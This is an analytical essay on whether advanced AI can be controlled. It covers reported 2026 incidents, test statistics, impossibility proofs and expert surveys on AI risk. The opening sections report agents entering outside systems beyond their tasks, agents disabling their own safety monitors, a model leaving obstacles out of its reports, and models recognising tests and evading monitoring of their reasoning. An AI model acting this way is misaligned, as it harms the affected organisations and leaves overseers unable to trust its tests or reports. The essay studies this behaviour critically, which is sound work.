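Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, usually during tests of hacking ability. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the main cases. Some critics blamed the companies' poor security, while other people worried that agents might come to pursue their own agenda.

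The companies' own explanations include both kinds of cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents disabled or weakened their own monitoring in October, and that OpenAI hadn't determined whether they were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix overzealousness, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring may keep doing so however people word its instructions.

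In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

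Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 and kept that rating for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes AI companies, tentatively agreed, though he thinks such ratings rest on impressions. These ratings are claims about degree. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers earlier models, includes the claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" and that people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The report also concedes that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Even a correct low rating for one model is therefore weak evidence about much stronger ones.

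Outsiders have had limited means of checking it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of that report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

### Counting failures

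The failure rate calculated from this record depends on what is counted. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That figure counts cases the company itself reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Anthropic counts four serious incidents of its own in which models gained access to outside systems during misconfigured tests.

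The number of opportunities is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. The first covered about 141,000 records of tests in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in records that the first search hadn't covered. It then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate was four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model will break into a real system when it has the opportunity and a reason to. Most of the 481 million records can't have offered such an opportunity, and nobody knows how many did.

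### How an optimist and a pessimist read the record

An optimist can point out that most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, often with safeguards deliberately switched off, and that none ended in catastrophe. The companies found the faults and changed their practices. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions. OpenAI gave up a release that would have earned it money. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that it described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. LeCun predicted roughly this pattern, in which small failures come first and countermeasures follow.

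A pessimist would point to how long the countermeasures took. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. In another case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from an attack it had begun, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. These agents were far from superintelligent, and models keep getting more capable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge harder, so he concludes from similar scores that "we are losing ground".

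His conclusion assumes that the same score means less on a stronger model. That is plausible, since a more capable agent can do more damage with the same tendency to exceed instructions. But it is an assumption about the tests, and an optimist could answer that keeping the rate steady as capability rises is an achievement.

The pessimist has the better case about present practice. Companies with strong reasons to avoid these incidents didn't prevent them, and were sometimes slow to notice them. It is harder to judge from the record whether control is feasible, because so many of the failures involved carelessness. A serious effort may have a much better chance of success than the record implies if careful isolation would have stopped these failures, but it may have no better chance if the agents would have found another way. It would help to know how often agents overstep when engineers have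 set everything up correctly, and whether that rate falls from one generation of models to the next. A change in the total number of incidents would be weak evidence, since companies run more agents every year and look harder for misbehaviour than they used to.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that the companies do everything right and a new model passes all its tests. As with yearly risks, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure in each. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

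p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With any higher value of p, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/n an upper 95 per cent confidence limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a death can't exclude a death rate of 5 per cent.

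For an AI model, 100,000 clean trials give a limit of three failures in 100,000. That sounds safe until one considers how often the model will act. If a company's agents take three million actions a day (an invented figure), the tests still allow 90 failures a day. Lower limits need many more trials:

| Failures allowed at three million actions a day | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90 a day | 100,000 |
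| 1 a day | 9 million |
| 1 a year | about 3.3 billion |
| 1 in a thousand years | about 3.3 trillion |

A computer can run billions of trials if each one is a short question and answer, but if each trial takes an agent a week, ten thousand agents working in parallel would need about 6,300 years to complete the trials in the third row.

The 90 failures are an upper limit, not an estimate. The true number may be zero, and most failures may be trivial. What a person should believe after the tests also depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses this question. Suppose that the failure rate is either one in a million or three in 100,000. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees 100,000 clean trials, should give the higher rate a probability of about 5 per cent. Someone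 who started out 99 per cent sure of the higher rate should still give it 84 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both reason well from the same tests and still disagree about how much to worry.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Some safety-critical systems must average less than one failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that software meets this requirement. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

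They also made the point without using confidence limits. If a program has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about its reliability, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about one half. Ten years of perfect operation would give about even odds of another ten. To have good odds of a century without failure, people need evidence beyond the fact that the program hasn't failed yet.

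Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence of reliability other than testing. Developers can follow good practice, track how quickly they are removing faults, or build in redundant parts. These help, but not by the factor of thousands or more that separates the reliability a feasible test can demonstrate from the reliability required. Formal proofs can help too, if someone can write down what the software should do. International safety standards have since adopted part of this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one of them, IEC 61508, accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

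The limit applies to what people can show in advance. A program may well be that reliable, and after enough years in service people may be able to say so. The limit therefore supports only a strict version of the verification claim, since ordinary testing can establish a modest level of reliability quite well. How much this matters depends on how bad a failure would be. A company can release a chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong answer and improve it later. For a serious loss of control that nobody could recover from, the acceptable rate might be one in a million years, and showing that by testing alone would require three million years of operation without a failure. Three million copies could complete that in one year, but the test would cover only that year's conditions.

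### Systems that recognise tests

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the 3/n rule holds only for independent trials with a constant chance of failure. A hundred thousand variations on the same ten questions are not independent trials. And the chance of failure isn't constant if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

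Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so n trials without a failure count as only n × (1 − s). If the model recognises 99 per cent of its tests, 100,000 such trials count as 1,000, and the upper limit on failures rises from 90 a day to 9,000. If it recognises every test, the trials set no upper limit on failures in use.

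OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had found with GPT-6 Astra. It also found the new model better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. This makes test recognition harder to detect, because that reasoning is one of the main places where researchers look for it. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

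Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been led to believe they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, so a bad test result can overstate the danger in ordinary use. There is still a danger, because a model that can't reliably tell a test from real life may mistake either one for the other.

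Researchers can make tests more realistic, watch models during ordinary use, or study their inner workings for signs that they recognise a test. The first two remedies work best for frequent, small failures, because people can observe many of them and survive. They are least useful for the failure that most concerns Yudkowsky, in which a capable system behaves well until it has a real chance to escape control permanently. Testers can simulate that chance, but a system that recognised the simulation would pass, and nobody can safely give it a real one.

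## Past claims of impossibility and present expert opinion

When tests can't settle whether people will control a superintelligence, both sides turn to history. Optimists cite the scientists who dismissed flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew, and pessimists cite the inventors who wasted their lives on perpetual motion. The reasons behind a claim of impossibility are a better guide to whether it will last than the confidence of the person making it.

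### Claims that fell and claims that stood

In the years before the Wright brothers' flight of December 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted that anyone would build a useful flying machine with the materials and engines then known. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so bigger machines are harder to keep in the air. This is correct, but the size at which flight becomes impossible also depends on speed. Flying twice as fast gives a wing four times the lift, and engines were improving.

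In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the search for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one at a time, which used more energy than it released. Leo Szilard soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom sets off others, and in 1942 a team in Chicago ran one. They could control it partly because a small share of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, less than 1%, come out some seconds after the rest, which gives people time to adjust the control rods. Nobody knew about this delay in 1933, and nobody could have worked it out from the idea of a chain reaction alone.

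Newcomb and Rutherford were describing the methods they could think of, whereas the proof that the circle can't be squared covers every possible construction. Squaring the circle means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. According to Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard*, René Descartes found that these tools can produce only lengths that can be written with whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π isn't the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so it can't be written this way.

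The claim has stood ever since, within its rules. The task can be done approximately by using 355/113 in place of π, which gives a square whose area differs from that of a circle one metre in radius by about a quarter of a square millimetre. Changing the tools also helps with a related problem, dividing any angle into three equal parts. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that this can't always be done with compass and straightedge, but it can be done with a straightedge that has two marks on it.

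The case against perpetual motion rests on a law of physics, not a theorem. An experiment could in principle overturn the conservation of energy, but so many measurements have agreed with the law that nobody expects this to happen.

A claim of impossibility that rests on failure to find a method may still be true, though such failure is much weaker evidence than a proof. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle or double the cube, or any machine said to run for ever. The Academy had mechanical arguments against perpetual motion, but it rejected the geometric constructions mostly because of a long run of failures. It was right in every case. Physicists settled on the conservation of energy in the 1840s, Wantzel proved in 1837 that the angle can't be trisected or the cube doubled with straightedge and compass,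 and Lindemann's 1882 proof ruled out squaring the circle.

### Theorems that stood while their meaning shrank

A theorem can also be correct and still mislead people about what they can do.

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only how probable each result of a measurement is. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, which fix every result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published an argument that no hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. He assumed that the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, which is true in quantum mechanics even when nobody can measure both at once. But he also applied this assumption to the hidden variables, where each quantity has one definite value and the "average" is that value.

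John Bell later gave an example of what goes wrong. In suitable units, the spin of an electron is always +1 or −1, whichever direction one measures it in. Quantum mechanics represents the spin along a diagonal as the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions, divided by √2. If definite values had to add up in the same way, the diagonal spin would be

(±1 ± 1)/√2

which is either 0 or about ±1.41, and never the +1 or −1 that experimenters find. So no hidden variables can satisfy the assumption. But there was no reason why they should, because measuring along the diagonal is a separate experiment and doesn't consist of adding two other results together.

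The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann objected to this assumption in 1935, but hardly any physicists noticed. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, and Bell published his analysis in 1966. Some philosophers of physics now think that von Neumann claimed less than his readers believed. Either way, the algebra was correct but the assumption was too strong, and most physicists considered the question closed for about twenty years.

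However, Bell had proved a different theorem in 1964, from more reasonable assumptions. It showed that any hidden variables that match the predictions of quantum mechanics must allow events in one place to instantly affect results far away. Many supporters of hidden variables had wanted to avoid this. Similarly, if someone finds a flaw in a proof that AGI is uncontrollable, a better proof may still follow.

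In the second case, people gave up a guarantee they turned out not to need. Computers on a network often have to agree on something, such as which of two customers bought the last ticket. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson studied asynchronous networks, in which a message may take any length of time to arrive. They proved that if even one computer might crash, no deterministic method (one that leaves nothing to chance) can guarantee that the others will ever agree. A computer that receives nothing from another can't determine whether it has crashed or is only slow. It could wait forever, but if it goes ahead, the other may turn out to be running and to have sold the ticket to somebody else. Whatever the method, some series of delays would keep the group undecided forever.

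Banks and online shops run on networks of computers that constantly have to agree with one another. Paxos, a method devised by Leslie Lamport, ensures that two computers never settle on different answers. It doesn't guarantee that they will ever settle on one, but in practice networks are reliable enough for them to do so quickly. Other methods assume some limit on delays. Michael Ben-Or's method, from 1983, isn't deterministic, because the computers toss coins when they are stuck. In a simplified version, three computers decide as soon as their coins match, which happens in a quarter of rounds. The chance that they are still undecided after 50 rounds is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. They could in theory go on tossing for ever, but the probability of that is zero.

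The third theorem is about obfuscation, which means scrambling a program's code so that people can run the program but not learn how it works. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied the most demanding version, in which people can learn nothing from the scrambled code that they couldn't learn by running the program, and proved that no method achieves this for every program. Their proof uses programs that output a secret when given their own code as input. However well the code is scrambled, anyone who has it can enter it and get the secret, which someone who can only run the program can't do.

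The same paper proposed a weaker target. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled program came from. Cryptographers published the first candidate for such a method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one on assumptions that most of their colleagues find credible. Their construction was far too slow for everyday use, but the weaker target is enough for many of the intended uses of obfuscation.

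The containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues resembles the last two cases because it doesn't rule out a cautious guard. In 2001, Barak and his colleagues didn't know whether anyone could reach their weaker target, and reaching it took about two decades. When computers have to agree with each other, a delay of a second does no harm. People still have to find out whether the weaker target for AGI can be reached and whether it would protect them.

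### Ellen's opposing case

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that selection among machines would defeat any attempt at control, thinks that optimists misread history. He treats an engineering problem as a list of properties that something must have all at once, and says that most problems anyone could specify this way are unsolvable. People think otherwise, he says, because they mostly hear about the problems that somebody solved. So he sees no reason to presume that safe AGI, one of the most complex and dangerous engineering problems anyone has thought of, is solvable.

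The bias he describes can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have attempted 1,000 hard problems and solved 100. If histories mention 80 per cent of the solved problems and 5 per cent of the rest, a reader will find 80 successes and 45 failures. People will seem to solve nearly two thirds of the problems they attempt, when the true figure is a tenth. The stories about Newcomb and Rutherford have the same fault, because people find sceptics who turned out to be right less interesting and tell fewer stories about them.

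There is also a bias in the other direction. If people wrongly believe a problem is impossible and stop trying to solve it, it stays unsolved and looks just like an unsolvable one. Some of the 900 failures in the example could be solvable problems that people gave up on.

Ellen's claim about specifiable problems is probably true, but like Yampolskiy's point that safe designs are rare, it would matter much only if engineers chose at random. Bicycle makers start with a combination of weight, strength and price that they have some reason to think they can achieve, and they change it if they fail. Ellen accepts that engineers have ways of picking solvable problems, but he says much of engineering is tinkering and failing.

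His argument is stronger for AGI than for bicycles, because people need the machine not to kill everyone and can't drop that requirement when it is hard to meet. But they can drop other requirements. Ellen has in mind a machine that runs forever, rewrites its own code and hardware, acts all over the world, and never stops benefiting everyone alive. Few people who work on control are asking for all of that. One of his own examples of an impossible problem is a database spread over many computers that is always consistent and always available, even when the network breaks into pieces. A theorem rules that out, but companies still run databases across many computers by deciding in advance whether to give up consistency or availability when the network breaks.

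Ellen also warns against relying on founders' confidence. In 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert, who had spent decades trying to give mathematics provably secure foundations, ended a speech in Königsberg with "We must know. We will know." Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before. This good warning applies equally to people who are confident that control is impossible.

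### Which past problems does AGI resemble?

Reasoning from history requires choosing a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar enough to the new one to learn from. There are several possible reference classes for AGI, and each has an obvious weakness.

| Reference class | What it suggests about control | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions that sceptics dismissed, such as aeroplanes | People will find a way | Inventors crashed many times and tried again |
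| Perpetual motion machines | Nobody will ever manage it | No known law of nature forbids control |
| Guarantees that theorems rule out, such as certain agreement on a network | A weaker version will work | A rare failure may be too costly to accept |
| Computers that human attackers try to break into | Attackers will keep getting in | Designers have some say in what an AI wants |
| Species that met a more intelligent species | The more intelligent one ends up in charge | No other species designed or trained human beings |

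Nobody has a proof that AGI is uncontrollable under every design, so the claim that nobody can control it doesn't yet belong with the proven impossibility of squaring the circle. That doesn't mean it belongs with Newcomb's doubts about flight. Flight is good evidence that something can be possible when experts see no way to do it, but poor evidence that people will succeed at the first attempt or by a given date. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliding experiments helped the Wright brothers, died after a crash in 1896, and others carried on with his results.

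There is no rule for deciding which similarities matter, so people tend to choose a reference class that suits what they already believe about technology. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace a related dispute, over whether AGI will transform society at all, more to differing views of history than to technical disagreements. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect profound change, with "skeptics", who don't, and find that the two camps disagree about how far ahead it makes sense to predict and whether progress keeps accelerating. One of their early examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extended the growth of coal extraction to progress in general and predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Adams had good data on coal output, but no good reason to think that everything else would follow the same trend.

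Fisher and Severini set aside whether AGI would be good or bad for people, but their point also applies to control. Someone who thinks of AI as the latest in a line of machines will compare it to aeroplanes, and someone who thinks of it as a new species will turn to the example in the last row of the table, so two people can read the same history and end up disagreeing more than before.

### Two ways of seeing AI

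Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

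| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
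| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, an outlook Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". People who agreed with one of the last two also tended to agree with the other, which he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These clusters group beliefs and don't show that the experts fall into two camps. The average response to most of the statements is near the middle of the scale, so many respondents may hold a bit of each view.

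The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered. Field recruited most of this group through the fellowship that funded his study.

He also found that people who knew the literature on AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be so, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The link is also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals will all pursue things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the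 belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Reading a short passage about AI barely changed respondents' opinions. For some of them, the passage was an essay in which Stuart Russell recalls Rutherford's "moonshine" remark.

### What AI researchers say about the worst outcomes

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, but the fullest account of the results is in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It published the results in September 2026, but the answers predate all of that year's incidents.

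The best-known question is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes this wording and the results of the 2023 round.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled, which exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean rose by only about two points. People who are guessing tend to pick round numbers like 5 and 10, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents gave 1 per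 cent or less. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is only a slight exaggeration for this question.

One version of the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause of the disaster. In 2023 its median answer was 10 per cent, while the general version's was 5. These can't both be right, since AI can't be more likely to ruin humanity through loss of control than to ruin it in any way at all. Different people answered the two versions, and mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the answers to the different versions as similar, which is fair if the aim is only to learn whether researchers think the risk is negligible. But the inconsistency shows that the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is unreliable.

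Wording matters even more for dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap in the previous round and adds that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups had responded to the 2023 round at similar rates. Portfolio says that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies publish less than they used to.

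Who answers a survey can affect the result more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to spend an evening at Harvard hearing about AI risk. Before the talk began, their mean answer to almost the same question was 50.5 per cent.

AI Impacts has also asked about alignment directly, after showing respondents Russell's description of the problem. In 2023, according to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, 41 per cent called it a very important problem, and a majority rated it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. The scale ran from "much easier" to "much harder" with no option for "can't be solved", so the answers don't distinguish respondents who think alignment will take thirty years from those who think it is logically impossible.

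Respondents didn't generally think that working on alignment was more valuable than working on other problems. A reader of thezvi suggested that they might consider alignment intractable, "either for now, or intrinsically so". The survey doesn't distinguish between these two very different beliefs.

### One number for many beliefs

Individual experts' estimates span the whole scale. The estimates below come from Field, from Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and from three news reports: the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* and the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

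| Who | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |
| Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher | About 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Hindustan Times |
| Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction from AI within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
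| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |

The third column shows why it is risky to rank these people by how worried they are. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50 per cent, which is compatible with his 10 per cent if the first figure covers all time and the second covers ten years. It also lists Paul Christiano at about 50 per cent. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a 22 per cent chance that AI takes over, so he can look like a pessimist or a moderate depending on which figure a list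 quotes.

Hinton also said "nobody knows how to estimate it", and some experts decline to try. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it between 60 and 80 per cent, while others thought it was low. A third group, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, said too little is known to give a figure.

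Yampolskiy's 99 per cent may look like what one would expect from a man who thinks control is impossible, but it doesn't follow from that belief. If he is right, people are certain to lose control of a superintelligence *if somebody builds one*. To get from there to 99 per cent, he must also be almost sure that somebody will build one and that the result will be a catastrophe. Leaving aside disasters that don't involve loss of control, such as deliberate misuse:

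P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(control fails | built) × P(catastrophe | control fails)

Three imaginary experts show how much the single figure hides:

| | Somebody builds it | Control then fails | Catastrophe follows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada thinks control is impossible but expects a lasting ban | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Bram expects careful companies to keep control | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
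| Chidi thinks control is impossible but that most uncontrolled AIs would leave people alone | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Ada, Bram and Chidi would all give the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, 10 per cent, though Ada and Chidi agree with Yampolskiy that control is impossible and Bram does not. Bram would want more money for control research, Ada would want people to defend the ban, and Chidi would want to know what makes an uncontrolled AI harmless. The median therefore doesn't show how many AI researchers think control is impossible, which could be all of them or none.

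Neither Field nor AI Impacts asked whether control is impossible or only unlikely. Field came closest with the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, but a person could reject the word "always" and still expect the off-switch to work nearly every time. Respondents to the Swedish poll were asked for one probability. Cybernews, a news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and over four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That poll did let respondents say that something is impossible, and 3.9 per cent said nobody can build AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews could easily have offered the same option in a question about *controlling* AGI.

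A better survey would ask separately about the existence claim and the verification claim. It would then ask how likely the leading developers are to make a serious effort, and how likely they are to succeed by 2040 if they do. It should also offer a "don't know" option, since the Swedish poll suggests that many respondents would choose it. Without such a survey, there is no basis for Yampolskiy's critics to say that most experts reject his thesis, or for him to count experts who are worried about AI as agreeing with it.

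## Combining the evidence into a judgement and a decision

No survey has asked experts to separate "impossible" from "unlikely", so anyone deciding what to do about AGI must estimate the chance of control from other evidence. That evidence is hard to combine, because a theorem either applies or doesn't, while experiments and history only make control seem more or less likely. One way to combine them is to estimate the probability that the theorem applies to the systems people will build.

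### What a proof is worth

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for scientific reports about disasters. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*, and the argument may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

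P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Allowing for a possible flaw hardly changes a moderate estimate, such as 10 per cent, but it matters when an argument puts a probability very close to 0 or 1. A proof of impossibility is the extreme case.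 P(X | A) is then zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero because the proof may be flawed.

For AGI, let X be that people keep control, and let A be that some proof to the contrary is sound and applies. Three things then have to be true, and the probabilities here are invented:

- the reasoning is valid (0.99)
- if so, the premises fit the systems people build (0.3)
- if so, the proof concerns the kind of control that matters (0.5)

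Multiplying them gives about 0.15, so the proof rules out control with a probability of 15 per cent. Suppose that people would otherwise have a 0.4 chance of success. The total is

P(control) = 0 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34

A proof that is almost certainly valid has therefore lowered the chance of control from 40 per cent to 34.

Checking the reasoning more carefully would barely change the answer. If a program such as Lean verified every step, raising the probability that the reasoning is valid from 0.99 to 1, the answer would still be 34 per cent. But if someone showed that the premises were 90 per cent likely to fit, the answer would drop to 22 per cent. The flaw in von Neumann's argument against hidden variables was also in an assumption rather than in the algebra.

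Ord and colleagues similarly separate an argument's theory, model and calculations. They require the theory and model to be *adequate*, not exactly true, meaning that they predict the features that matter as precisely as the purpose requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for the orbits of electrons. Likewise, the computability proofs may be an adequate guide to a hostile superintelligence that writes its own code but a poor guide to a system that engineers built to be checkable.

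The 0.15 is not the probability that control is impossible, because control might also be impossible for a reason nobody has discovered. The 0.4 has to allow for that possibility, but it must not already include a deduction for the proof, or the proof will be counted twice.

A second proof adds to the first only to the extent that the two are independent. If another proof independently had a 0.15 chance of applying, the probability of control would fall to 29 per cent. Five such proofs would lower it to 18 per cent. But most of the computability proofs assume that a checker must be right about every program, so they tend to apply or fail to apply together. Yao's five "pillars" have the same weakness, because four of them become much weaker once people tolerate some error.

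### Two people who agree on a number

People who give the same figure of 0.4 can also hold different beliefs. For example, Ann might think there is a 40 per cent chance that the control problem has a solution and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance per decade that people will find it. Ben might be sure that a solution exists but give people only a 20 per cent chance per decade of finding it. Both would put the chance of finding a solution in the next ten years at 20 per cent.

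| Chance that people have found a solution | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| After one decade | 20% | 20% |
| After two decades | 30% | 36% |
| After five decades | 39% | 67% |
| Ever | 40% | 100% |

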